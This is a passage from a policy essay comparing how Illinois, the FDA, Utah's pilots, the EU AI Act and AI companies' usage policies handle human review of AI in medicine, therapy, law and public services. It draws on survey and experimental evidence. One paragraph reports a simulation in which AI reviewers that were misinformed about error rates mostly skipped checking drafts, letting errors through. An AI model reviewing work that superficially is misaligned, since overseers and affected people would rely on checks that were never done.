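*Administrative support* includes booking appointments, billing, processing insurance claims and drafting messages about practical arrangements. *Supplementary support* includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. A therapist may use AI for both but stays fully responsible for the results. Before using AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's agreement. Ticking a box on a general terms-of-use page doesn't count as agreement.

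The third kind is *therapeutic communication*, which covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental health, including offering reassurance. Here the Act stops a therapist from letting AI do any of four things:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
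- detect emotions or mental states

Only the second of these is about direct use. The first and third require human review, so an AI could draft a whole treatment plan if the therapist read and approved it. The ban on detecting emotions is broader because it applies even if only the therapist sees the result. On a plain reading, it rules out software that searches session notes for signs of suicidal thinking and alerts the therapist.

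Illinois also prohibits companies, and anyone else, from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. It was also meant to protect therapists. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a description of the law as protecting the jobs of the state's thousands of qualified providers. Both aims have some public support, since mental health chatbots were among the least popular uses in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey and people seem to dislike AI taking over caring jobs. But the aims can conflict when someone can't find or afford a therapist, because reserving therapy for therapists then protects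 the profession more clearly than it protects that person.

The law also handles supervised practice badly. Suppose a therapist wants a client with panic attacks to rehearse breathing exercises between sessions with a chatbot that he sets up, and he plans to read the transcripts. The Act forbids this because the chatbot would be offering her therapeutic strategies directly. Yet she can ask a general chatbot for the same exercises at home, with nobody reading the transcripts. The Act exempts self-help resources that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy, which plausibly covers a general chatbot. A client might trust a chatbot more if her therapist recommended it, and so be less likely to notice its mistakes. That is a reasonable argument for the ban, but it has to be weighed against losing the therapist's review of the transcripts.

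The Act's four prohibitions on AI apply to licensed professionals, a term it defines in a way that leaves out physicians. Read literally, they therefore don't cover psychiatrists, who are physicians. But the same literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can hardly have meant.

Utah took a different approach the same year. H.B. 452 lets companies offer mental health chatbots to the public but limits what the chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are chatbots, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. People in Utah can therefore openly use a kind of product that companies may not offer in Illinois.

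### Software for doctors and software for patients

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from that definition. The agency explains how it applies the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on programs that help with medical decisions. Software has to meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

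1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

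The third condition separates professional from public use. A program that suggests blood pressure drugs to a doctor can meet all four conditions, but the same program fails the third if its maker offers it to patients. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". The maker can still sell the patient version, but only by meeting the FDA's requirements for devices, which are stricter for riskier products. The doctor's version doesn't have to meet those requirements.

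The reason for the difference is in the fourth condition. A doctor who can see why the program suggests a drug is in a position to reject the suggestion, but most patients are not. In an experiment described earlier, readers could not reliably tell inaccurate AI advice from a doctor's. However, the condition requires only that the doctor be able to check the suggestion, while human review in the ICO's sense means that somebody actually checks it. The FDA has been concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests, and the law firm Cooley used the term in the title of its commentary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

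The FDA loosened its reading of the conditions on 6 January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed limits with no clear basis in the law (Covington, 2026). Among other changes, the agency will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment instead of several options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A list of options at least makes the doctor choose, so this change relies more heavily on the doctor's own judgement. The industry guide *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (Chen, 2026) reports that the agency replaced the 6 January text with a revised version on 29 January.

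The agency also relaxed its policy on wellness products, which people buy and use themselves. It will not focus its oversight on those that measure things like blood pressure. So the 2026 changes relaxed oversight of some direct public uses as well as professional ones.

These rules handle general chatbots worst. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A symptom checker sold to patients is a device, but a general assistant usually is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. About a third of American adults use chatbots for health, so most of the public's direct use of medical AI probably falls outside a rule meant to protect people who can't check the advice. Asking the FDA to review every general assistant as a medical device would also be hard to defend, since these products do many things unrelated to medicine.

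The rule can also be strict about uses the public accepts. Many people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey were happy with AI assessing scans for cancer. But AI that helps a radiologist read a scan fails the first condition because it analyses a medical image, however carefully the radiologist checks its output. The FDA's caution here is based on the kind of data, not on who uses the software.

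### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026, differs from the other rules because patients deal with the AI from the start. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician oversight and a price starting at $4.99 a month. The patient answers health questions and uploads photos of her face in different lighting. The AI maps her skin and recommends a treatment, and she then checks in every week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

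Prescribing normally requires a licence. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to waive or relax a state rule for a limited time, if the agency responsible for the profession also signs. The company stays liable for mistakes, and every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence.

The agreement limits the risks before any review takes place. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Some patients trigger a *hard stop*, which means the system must block the request or pass it to a human. They include anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne.

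Human oversight then loosens in stages:

| Stage | What physicians do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | Before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions every week | After the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement | After the AI has issued them |

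Only the first stage counts as human review. In the later stages the AI makes an autonomous decision and somebody may correct it afterwards.

Nolla and the state describe the move from stage 1 to stage 2 differently. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that stage 1 covers the first 100 patients and stage 2 roughly the next 500. According to the state, Nolla can apply to move on only if the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases".

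The difference matters because 100 patients is a small sample. If an AI misses no hard stops in $n$ cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 3% after 100 cases and 1% after 300. The agreement test also becomes more reliable with more cases. An AI that agreed with physicians only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, and well under a 1% chance over 300. Fadul said that Nolla had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, but those patients were not waiting for a prescription.

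Sampling at stage 3 has similar limits. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10% audit has about a 41% chance of including at least one error ($1 - 0.9^5$). That chance would be alarming for heart drugs but easier to defend for acne cream.

The pilot would serve a patient badly if her rash looked like acne but was something else that tretinoin would irritate. At stage 1, two physicians would see her photos before she got the cream, but at stage 2 she could use it for days before anyone looked at them. She can ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any time, but she would first have to suspect a mistake.

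Doctors on the state's medical board have objected to an earlier Utah pilot that sounds less risky. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In an April letter, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the 14 board members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)).

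The dispute was partly about whether renewing a prescription is routine. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that it often isn't, because somebody has to check whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue and whether a new medicine interacts with the old one. Incidents reported early on ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the law firm's article on the dispute. That is reassuring, but early reports could miss problems such as an overlooked blood test, which might do no visible harm for months.

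Utah has tightened the programme rather than suspending it. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before its AI could issue renewals without a physician checking them first. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record on one group no longer counts towards another. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list. The board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and reviews new proposals. KSL reports that board members helped to develop the acne pilot.

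Utah's office notes that its agreements set aside only state rules and do not affect the FDA's authority over devices. Nolla's software analyses photos of skin and advises patients directly, so it would probably fail the first and third of the FDA's conditions.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of the five rules that gives separate protections to people who deal with an AI and to people it affects in other ways. For direct use, Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime are exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. If police in an EU country used a chatbot like the fictional Bobbybot to take crime reports, it would therefore have to identify itself as AI.

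The Act also lists *high-risk* uses, including evaluating pupils' learning, assessing eligibility for public benefits, judging creditworthiness, sorting emergency calls and identifying people remotely by their faces. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

The provider of a high-risk system must make it possible for a person to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer, such as a school or a benefits office, must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. When a listed system makes or helps make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person. The Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Two people must normally verify a face recognition match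 before anyone acts on it, though countries can waive this for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

Most of these protections are not yet in force. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply six days later.

| Duty | Applies from |
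|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Not supplying or using AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight and notice for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits or exams | 2 December 2027 |
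| Human oversight for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for marking come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and the dates for the new prohibitions come from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the date for stand-alone systems, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, gives the date for products. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on disclosure and on which systems count as high-risk.

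Because of the postponement, from August 2026 until December 2027 the Act does more for people who use AI directly in low-stakes conversations than for people facing serious decisions that officials make with it. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a refund has a right under the Act to know that it is a machine, but someone whose benefit claim an official decides using an AI score does not yet have a right under the Act to know about the score. The EU's data protection law already covers decisions that a computer makes alone, but it gives less help when an official makes the final decision and relies on the AI.

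Even after 2028, the Act will handle one common use, AI-assisted diagnosis, badly. The duty to notify applies to the list of high-risk uses, but most AI that helps doctors diagnose comes under the Act by another route, as part of a medical device. The disclosure duty in Article 50 doesn't help the patient either, because she doesn't deal with the AI directly. Even if properly trained staff oversee the AI, the Act wouldn't require the hospital to tell her that AI was used. Most Americans in the Pew survey wanted patients to be told when AI makes a diagnosis. Europeans may feel differently, and national rules on consent to treatment may fill the gap in some countries.

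### What triggers each rule

One way to find out what triggers a rule is to change a single feature of a case and see whether the outcome changes.

| Rule | Change who deals with the AI | Take away the professional's check | Raise the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Changes the outcome: a teacher may ask a chatbot for practice questions, a 12-year-old may not | Little change: the city bars AI from grading, and staff answer for whatever else they produce | Changes the outcome for staff: a lesson plan is allowed, a grade is not |
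| Illinois | Changes the outcome: AI may draft a treatment plan for the therapist but not discuss it with the client | Changes the outcome: the therapist must approve the plan | No change: mild stress and a suicidal crisis fall under the same rule |
| FDA | Changes the outcome: advice to a doctor can be exempt, advice to a patient is generally not | Changes the outcome if the doctor can't see the basis for the advice | Changes how strictly the agency regulates a device |
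| Utah's acne pilot | Not applicable: the patient always deals with the AI | Allowed only after good results | Changes the outcome: a cream is allowed, a pill is not |
| EU AI Act | Changes whether people must be told that they are dealing with AI | Not allowed for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Changes nearly everything else |

Direct contact with AI matters most in Illinois and in New York's rule for pupils. The FDA's rule, though it looks similar, depends on whether the person who receives the advice is qualified to judge it. A doctor typing questions into the software has as much contact with it as a patient would. In the EU, contact triggers a fairly light duty, disclosure, while the heavier duties depend on the stakes. Utah hardly considers contact. It limits what the AI may prescribe and bases the level of physician oversight on the results.

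Rules based on direct contact with AI appeal to regulators because it is usually easier to establish whether a pupil typed into a chatbot than how much harm a wrong answer might have done her. Rules based on stakes need a list of uses, and such lists omit some uses or misclassify others, as the EU's does with medical devices. New York's trouble with software updates suggests that contact rules are also getting harder to enforce, because a program that had no chatbot in June may have one by September.

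Rules based on contact with AI also miss uses that people strongly dislike, such as deciding insurance claims, the least popular use in the Pew survey on health care. None of the four American rules restricts an insurer's use of AI to refuse a claim, though some states have separate laws on it. The EU's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but does not clearly include claims decisions. The Illinois Act mentions insurance claims only in allowing therapists to use AI to process them.

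## How far regulators and AI companies should follow public acceptance

New York City and Illinois let professionals use AI for some tasks while keeping pupils and therapy clients away from it. Public acceptance could justify rules like these, by the following argument:

1. Public services should use AI only in ways that the public consents to.
2. People accept indirect use more readily than direct use.
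3. So AI should reach professionals first and the public later.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that professionals catch the AI's mistakes and that the public loses little by waiting.

### Whose consent counts

In *License to build* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute gives a practical reason to follow public acceptance. Parker argues that public bodies need public permission to use AI successfully, and that moving faster than people are comfortable with can make it harder for those bodies to use AI at all. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues add a democratic reason in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025). Members of the public will use these systems, feel their effects and elect the politicians who govern them, so rules that ignore their views may lose legitimacy.

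A majority can approve a use of AI that only a minority has to put up with. Suppose a council wants AI to decide housing benefit claims, and 50 of its 1,000 residents claim the benefit. If all 50 claimants object and 80% of the other residents approve, a poll will show 76% support. The poll would be accurate but a bad guide to whether the council should go ahead. Facial recognition is a milder real example because it worries Black and Asian people in Britain more than it worries the public as a whole.

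Parker could reply that consent should mean the agreement of the people affected, not of everyone. Many people outside the minority would probably agree with her, since participants in the institute's research opposed uses of AI that might create a "two-tier society". This version of the premise is much more plausible, but it requires different evidence, because the council would have to ask its 50 claimants whether they agree. Parker warns that research often misses the people who use public services most.

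Consent also normally means that someone could have refused. In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, argues that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied to them and to opt out where it matters. Governments do many things without each person's agreement, including most policing, but elections and laws give them the authority to do so, and courts can protect the people who lost the vote. A poll showing that most people accept a use of AI doesn't give the minority that protection.

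### Accepting what people have not noticed

The second premise is already doubtful, because direct contact explains little of the difference between popular and unpopular uses. People may also accept some indirect uses only because they have never heard of them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of police facial recognition, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan applicants and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. A benefits office may receive no complaints about its AI because claimants don't know it uses any. One participant in the research that Parker describes thought public services already used AI "in a slightly underhand way".

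Police facial recognition is a good counterexample to this objection because it shows that an indirect use can become well known and stay popular. Nine in ten people have heard of it, and most still support it. But not every use will stay as popular. Between the institute's two surveys, concern rose most notably about welfare assessment, although most people still hadn't heard of it.

Many Americans are evidently more willing to use AI than to have it make decisions about them, which runs against the premise that people accept AI more readily when they don't interact with it themselves. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% use AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring,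 loans, college admission, parole or medical priority, even though applicants and prisoners might never interact with the AI that makes those decisions.

Only a narrower version of the second premise holds up: people are more willing to accept AI in serious matters when a competent person stays in charge. Giving AI to professionals first therefore makes sense mainly if they notice its mistakes.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

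Qualified people sometimes miss glaring errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American appeal in which a filing had cited court cases that did not exist. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial court, which relied on them in an order that a higher court later set aside. The paper also cites research that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45% when AI summarized clinical notes. A doctor who reads 20 summaries a day could go days without seeing invented content, and so has little reason to expect it in the next summary.

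Experiments give a better idea of what goes wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were true, with different kinds of help from an AI. The researchers concentrated on statements about which the AI was fairly unsure:

- Some participants saw the AI's verdict. They relied on it too much, so it helped them most when it was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Overall they did no better than people without it.
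- Others saw only the evidence that the AI had collected, along with search results. This raised their accuracy to 71.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem. The researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One kind of help, showing people the AI's output directly, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On the others, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Seeing the output didn't make people less accurate on those questions, so many of them would probably have gone wrong anyway. But a reviewer is there for the cases the AI gets wrong, and the help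 added little in those.

Reviewers who trust an AI too much may stop checking its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a simulation of this, though the reviewers seem to have been AI models, so its figures may not apply to people. Some reviewers were told that 3% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, when 30% did. In 29 of that group's 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, while every reviewer who knew the true rate did some checking. Across the whole experiment, reviewers who looked up a line exposing the error always corrected it. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where the reviewer hadn't looked up such a line.

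People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is known as the *low-prevalence effect*. Someone reviewing an AI that is right 98% of the time may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than someone reviewing an AI that is right 80% of the time. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the related point that errors that seem too rare to notice in single documents add up over thousands of them.

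Human review can work well, however. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply to the sceptics. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court to rule in its favour by default. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although the files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that the court should have rejected 4% of them and awarded less in another 10%.

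They then built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant passage or table in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who didn't. The students had more time than court staff do, so the effect in a real court could differ. But the design resembles the one that worked in the fact-checking experiment, because reviewers can check the evidence directly instead of relying on the AI's judgment. Debtors would gain most, even though they never use the software, because only 6% of defendants in these cases respond at all.

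*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which software that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than less demanding software. A hospital that chooses its software based on staff preference could easily end up with the less safe version.

### What review is worth in 10,000 answers

Suppose a public service uses AI to answer 10,000 personal questions. These are the assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

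- The AI gets 2% of the answers wrong, which is 200 answers.
- A professional spends two minutes on each answer before the service sends it, which takes 333 hours.
- The professional never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors caught | Wrong answers sent | Hours of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | None |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 2.8 |
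| 10% | 20 | 180 | 16.7 |

If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, each error caught takes under three hours of review, which is well worth the time if a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. If they catch only 10%, the service spends the same 333 hours and still sends 180 wrong answers. It could get the same result without a reviewer by improving the AI until it is wrong 1.8% of the time instead of 2%.

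The third assumption is too generous, because reviewers also "correct" things that were right. If *N* is the number of answers, *e* the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, the number of wrong answers sent is

$$W = N\,[\,e(1-c) + (1-e)f\,]$$

If the reviewer also makes 1% of the right answers wrong, that adds 98 errors. The careful reviewer then lets out 178 wrong answers, only 22 fewer than the 200 without review. The careless reviewer lets out 278, so the service would do better without a reviewer. With an error rate of 2%, review reduces errors only if *c*, the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, is more than 49 times *f*, the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. That multiple rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

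Members of the public also notice some of an AI's mistakes themselves, so the choice between direct and indirect use depends partly on how many more a professional would catch. Suppose an AI gives 200 wrong answers to medical questions. If patients would catch 10% of them and doctors 60%, going through doctors prevents 100 more wrong answers from doing harm. If doctors also catch only 10%, going through them prevents no additional harm, and patients have to wait for an appointment. People who tell pollsters that they want a human to check the AI are presumably imagining a doctor who catches most of the errors.

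### People with no professional to turn to

Waiting for public acceptance does the most harm to people who can't get a professional's help. Worledge and colleagues cite research finding that about three quarters of American civil cases involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. In Britain, NatCen found that about half of the public see faster access to support as a key benefit of mental health chatbots, including 52% of people on the left and 50% on the right. On balance, though, these chatbots worry people more than they appeal to them.

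Suppose the professionals have time to review only 4,000 of the 10,000 questions, and they catch 60% of the errors without making any correct answers wrong.

| Arrangement | People who get an answer | Wrong answers | People who get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewed answers | 4,000 | 32 | 6,000 |
| AI answers everyone directly | 10,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Professionals review 4,000, AI answers the rest directly | 10,000 | 152 | 0 |

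Refusing to let AI answer the other 6,000 people prevents 120 wrong answers but also 5,880 right ones, so 49 right answers are lost for each wrong one avoided. That loss is far too large for questions about filling in a form, but it could be justified for questions about how much insulin to take. A better policy would give the professionals the 4,000 most dangerous questions, which would reduce harm by more than the table shows.

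One argument for waiting is that patients may question a hospital's chatbot less than they would question ChatGPT, because it carries the hospital's authority. The mixed arrangement can also turn into a two-tier service, in which people with money or patience see a professional and everyone else gets a chatbot. That worry is serious if the chatbot becomes a reason to employ fewer doctors. It is weaker if those 6,000 people would otherwise get no answer, or would use a general chatbot unconnected to the service, as many people already do for health questions.

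### Opinion moves faster than rules

A regulator that followed the polls would also have to keep changing its position. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues report that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. King's College London found that the share of people in Britain who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Information can also move opinion in two directions at once, as it did when the English parents grew more comfortable with teachers' tools but more doubtful about the data behind them.

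People's reasons seem to change less than their overall judgments. Parker finds that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys, people's views of the benefits stayed about the same for uses like cancer assessment while their concern rose. Britons asked for laws and a way to appeal in both surveys, and more strongly in the second. A regulator can safely base rules on people's wish for someone to appeal to, because that wish would still make sense if support for a particular chatbot rose or fell by 10 points.

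### German opinion and the EU's risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes drawn up by experts and officials. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary people's judgements match those classes. In June 2025 they surveyed 488 Germans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read about a tenant and a landlord who each use AI to ask about their rights (*legal consultation*). The two can't agree and go to court, where another AI tool proposes a settlement without a human judge (*legal mediation*).

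As Kieslich and colleagues read the Act, mediation is high-risk and consultation is not. Respondents rated the two almost identically on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, giving consultation an average of 3.29 and mediation 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. With this many respondents, sampling error could hide a true difference of about 0.14 at most, so the public doesn't seem to see a difference as large as the legal one.

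That doesn't show that the EU got its classes wrong. Respondents rated the balance of benefits and risks, while the Act's classes concern risk. Someone who thought mediation much more dangerous than consultation, but also much more useful because it would settle the dispute and save months of waiting, could give both the same score. The order of the questions may have made the ratings more similar, since the same people judged both uses after reading one story. A quarrel over rent is also a fairly mild case, and several respondents treated it as simple. An AI that settled custody of a child would probably have scored lower.

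Respondents' written answers are more useful than their ratings. AI errors were the most common worry for both consultation and mediation. The lack of a human element came second for mediation and third for consultation, behind gaps in the AI's legal knowledge. The most common benefit people named for consultation was help with procedure, such as drafting documents, and for mediation it was saving time. Some respondents thought no AI should replace a judge, a view that would put AI mediation in the EU's prohibited class. Others hoped that an AI would be more neutral than a judge, or that it would help people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

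People who thought AI was fair were more accepting of both uses. Neither their view of how fair the German legal system is nor their knowledge and use of AI made a significant difference. Together, the measures explained only about 11% of the differences in acceptance, so most of what separates supporters from opponents remains unknown.

Kieslich and colleagues conclude that society is unlikely to agree on legal AI soon, so services should offer it alongside human help, not in place of it. The example of the 10,000 questions supports the same arrangement for a different reason. Kieslich and colleagues also want companies and regulators to consider the public's concerns when assessing risk, because the Act mostly leaves companies to assess their own systems. That is a sensible use of the survey, but it would be a mistake to let average scores decide the risk classes. A score of 3.28 for AI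 mediation could come from a public that finds it mildly useful or from one that is bitterly divided.

### What regulators can take from the public

A right to reach a human is the option based most on public opinion. In a 2026 Johns Hopkins poll, more than 70% of respondents supported it. The right gives people back both a choice and human contact, so a regulator doesn't need to know which they miss more, and people who like the chatbot can still use it. But if most callers ask for a person, as they do on the city enquiry line in Riverside, the AI saves little money, and a service under pressure will be tempted to make the queue for a person very long. The right is therefore of little use without a maximum waiting time.

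Disclosing the use of AI takes little effort, and it matters most for people who never deal with the AI themselves, since they have no other way of finding out. It should be compulsory because patients think slightly less of a doctor who admits to using AI, which gives doctors a reason not to mention it. But telling a claimant that AI helped decide her case doesn't help her unless she can also challenge the result.

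Public opinion should count least in checks before deployment, at least on whether a system works. A regulator can't learn from a poll whether reviewers catch 60% of the errors or 10%. A benefits office can find out by slipping known errors into a sample of cases and counting how many its staff correct, though *Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. The test should cover the staff and the software together, because both need to be good. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

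*Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If software sends only its doubtful cases to a person, nobody sees the cases where it was confident but wrong. The paper recommends that public bodies record who justifies an assessment of the system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The public wants such checks. More than 75% of Britons in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey thought it very important for government or independent regulators to have a range of safety powers over AI, and CENTRIC found similar demand for accountability before police forces deploy AI.

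Under staged oversight, as in Utah's acne pilot, the amount of review a system gets depends on its results. This suits services where mistakes come to light quickly much better than decisions like early release from prison, where an office may never learn that it wrongly refused someone. Staged oversight also has to allow for the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct prescriptions will probably be less alert when the AI makes a mistake, so their agreement with it becomes weaker evidence the longer it goes without one.

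Deliberative panels can help with questions that testing can't settle, such as whether 49 useful answers justify one harmful one, and whether that changes when the harm falls on people who are already badly treated. A panel on welfare AI should include far more claimants than a random sample would, and should hear the measured error rates before it discusses them. Its members should also be able to question the experts directly, which the English parents could not. The government should have to explain any decision to go against the panel, so that officials can't quietly ignore it.

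### What AI companies already require

AI companies write rules of their own, and these bind customers in countries whose legislatures have passed nothing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, including the businesses that build products on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It names 11 high-risk areas, among them medicine, law, credit, insurance, employment, education and public benefits. When a business uses Claude to advise or decide about an individual in one of these areas, two things must happen:

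- A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with the authority to change it, before the individual receives it as advice or anyone acts on it.
- The individual must be clearly told that AI helped to produce it.

Separately, any chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI. Much as in the EU's AI Act, the rules require disclosure for direct use and review for high-stakes use.

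Some details of the policy fit public opinion surprisingly well. It counts marking an exam that decides graduation as high-risk, but not marking a class test, which is close to where English parents and pupils drew the line. It also waives review for some decisions that go entirely in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit, but not for partial payments. People seem to mind AI less when it is used to find reasons to help them. A wrongly paid claim also hurts the claimant much less than a wrongly refused one, though whoever pays for the mistake may see it differently.

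Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's new usage policy with the September 2025 version, which had seven broad high-risk categories. Automatically generated content for publication, including news, is no longer in a high-risk category, so the rules no longer require human review of it. Anthropic can now also act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old policy required it to learn of one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

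OpenAI's *Usage policies* (version of 20 November 2026) take a similar approach. Customers may not build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in 12 areas, including education, housing, insurance and medicine.

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice concerns tools that advise "others". A start-up can't offer a chatbot that gives tenants tailored legal advice without a lawyer's involvement, but a tenant can ask ChatGPT about her own case. Illinois leaves the same gap in therapy. Anthropic's policy is less clear about people who ask on their own behalf. Someone who asks Claude about her own symptoms counts as a user, and she can hardly be expected to have a doctor review the reply before she reads it. The policy does exempt general information,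 but that is hard to separate from personal advice. If a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen, "The two together raise the risk of bleeding" is general information and "You shouldn't take it" is personal medical advice, but she would act on both in the same way.

Companies can also be stricter than the public. Anthropic prohibits using its products for facial recognition, and OpenAI prohibits identifying people remotely in real time by their faces or bodies in public places. Either rule would stop a British police force from running its camera vans on that company's models, although most people in the Ipsos poll supported the vans. Both companies leave room for exceptions in agreements with governments. A company is entitled to refuse a popular use that it thinks is wrong or too risky, and a police force can buy the software elsewhere. Dropping a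 safeguard because a poll showed that users didn't mind would be much harder to defend.

Public distrust is a reason to be cautious about leaving these decisions to AI companies. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues cite a July 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. In Britain that year, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. People who trust neither companies nor government will want evidence that they or someone independent can check.

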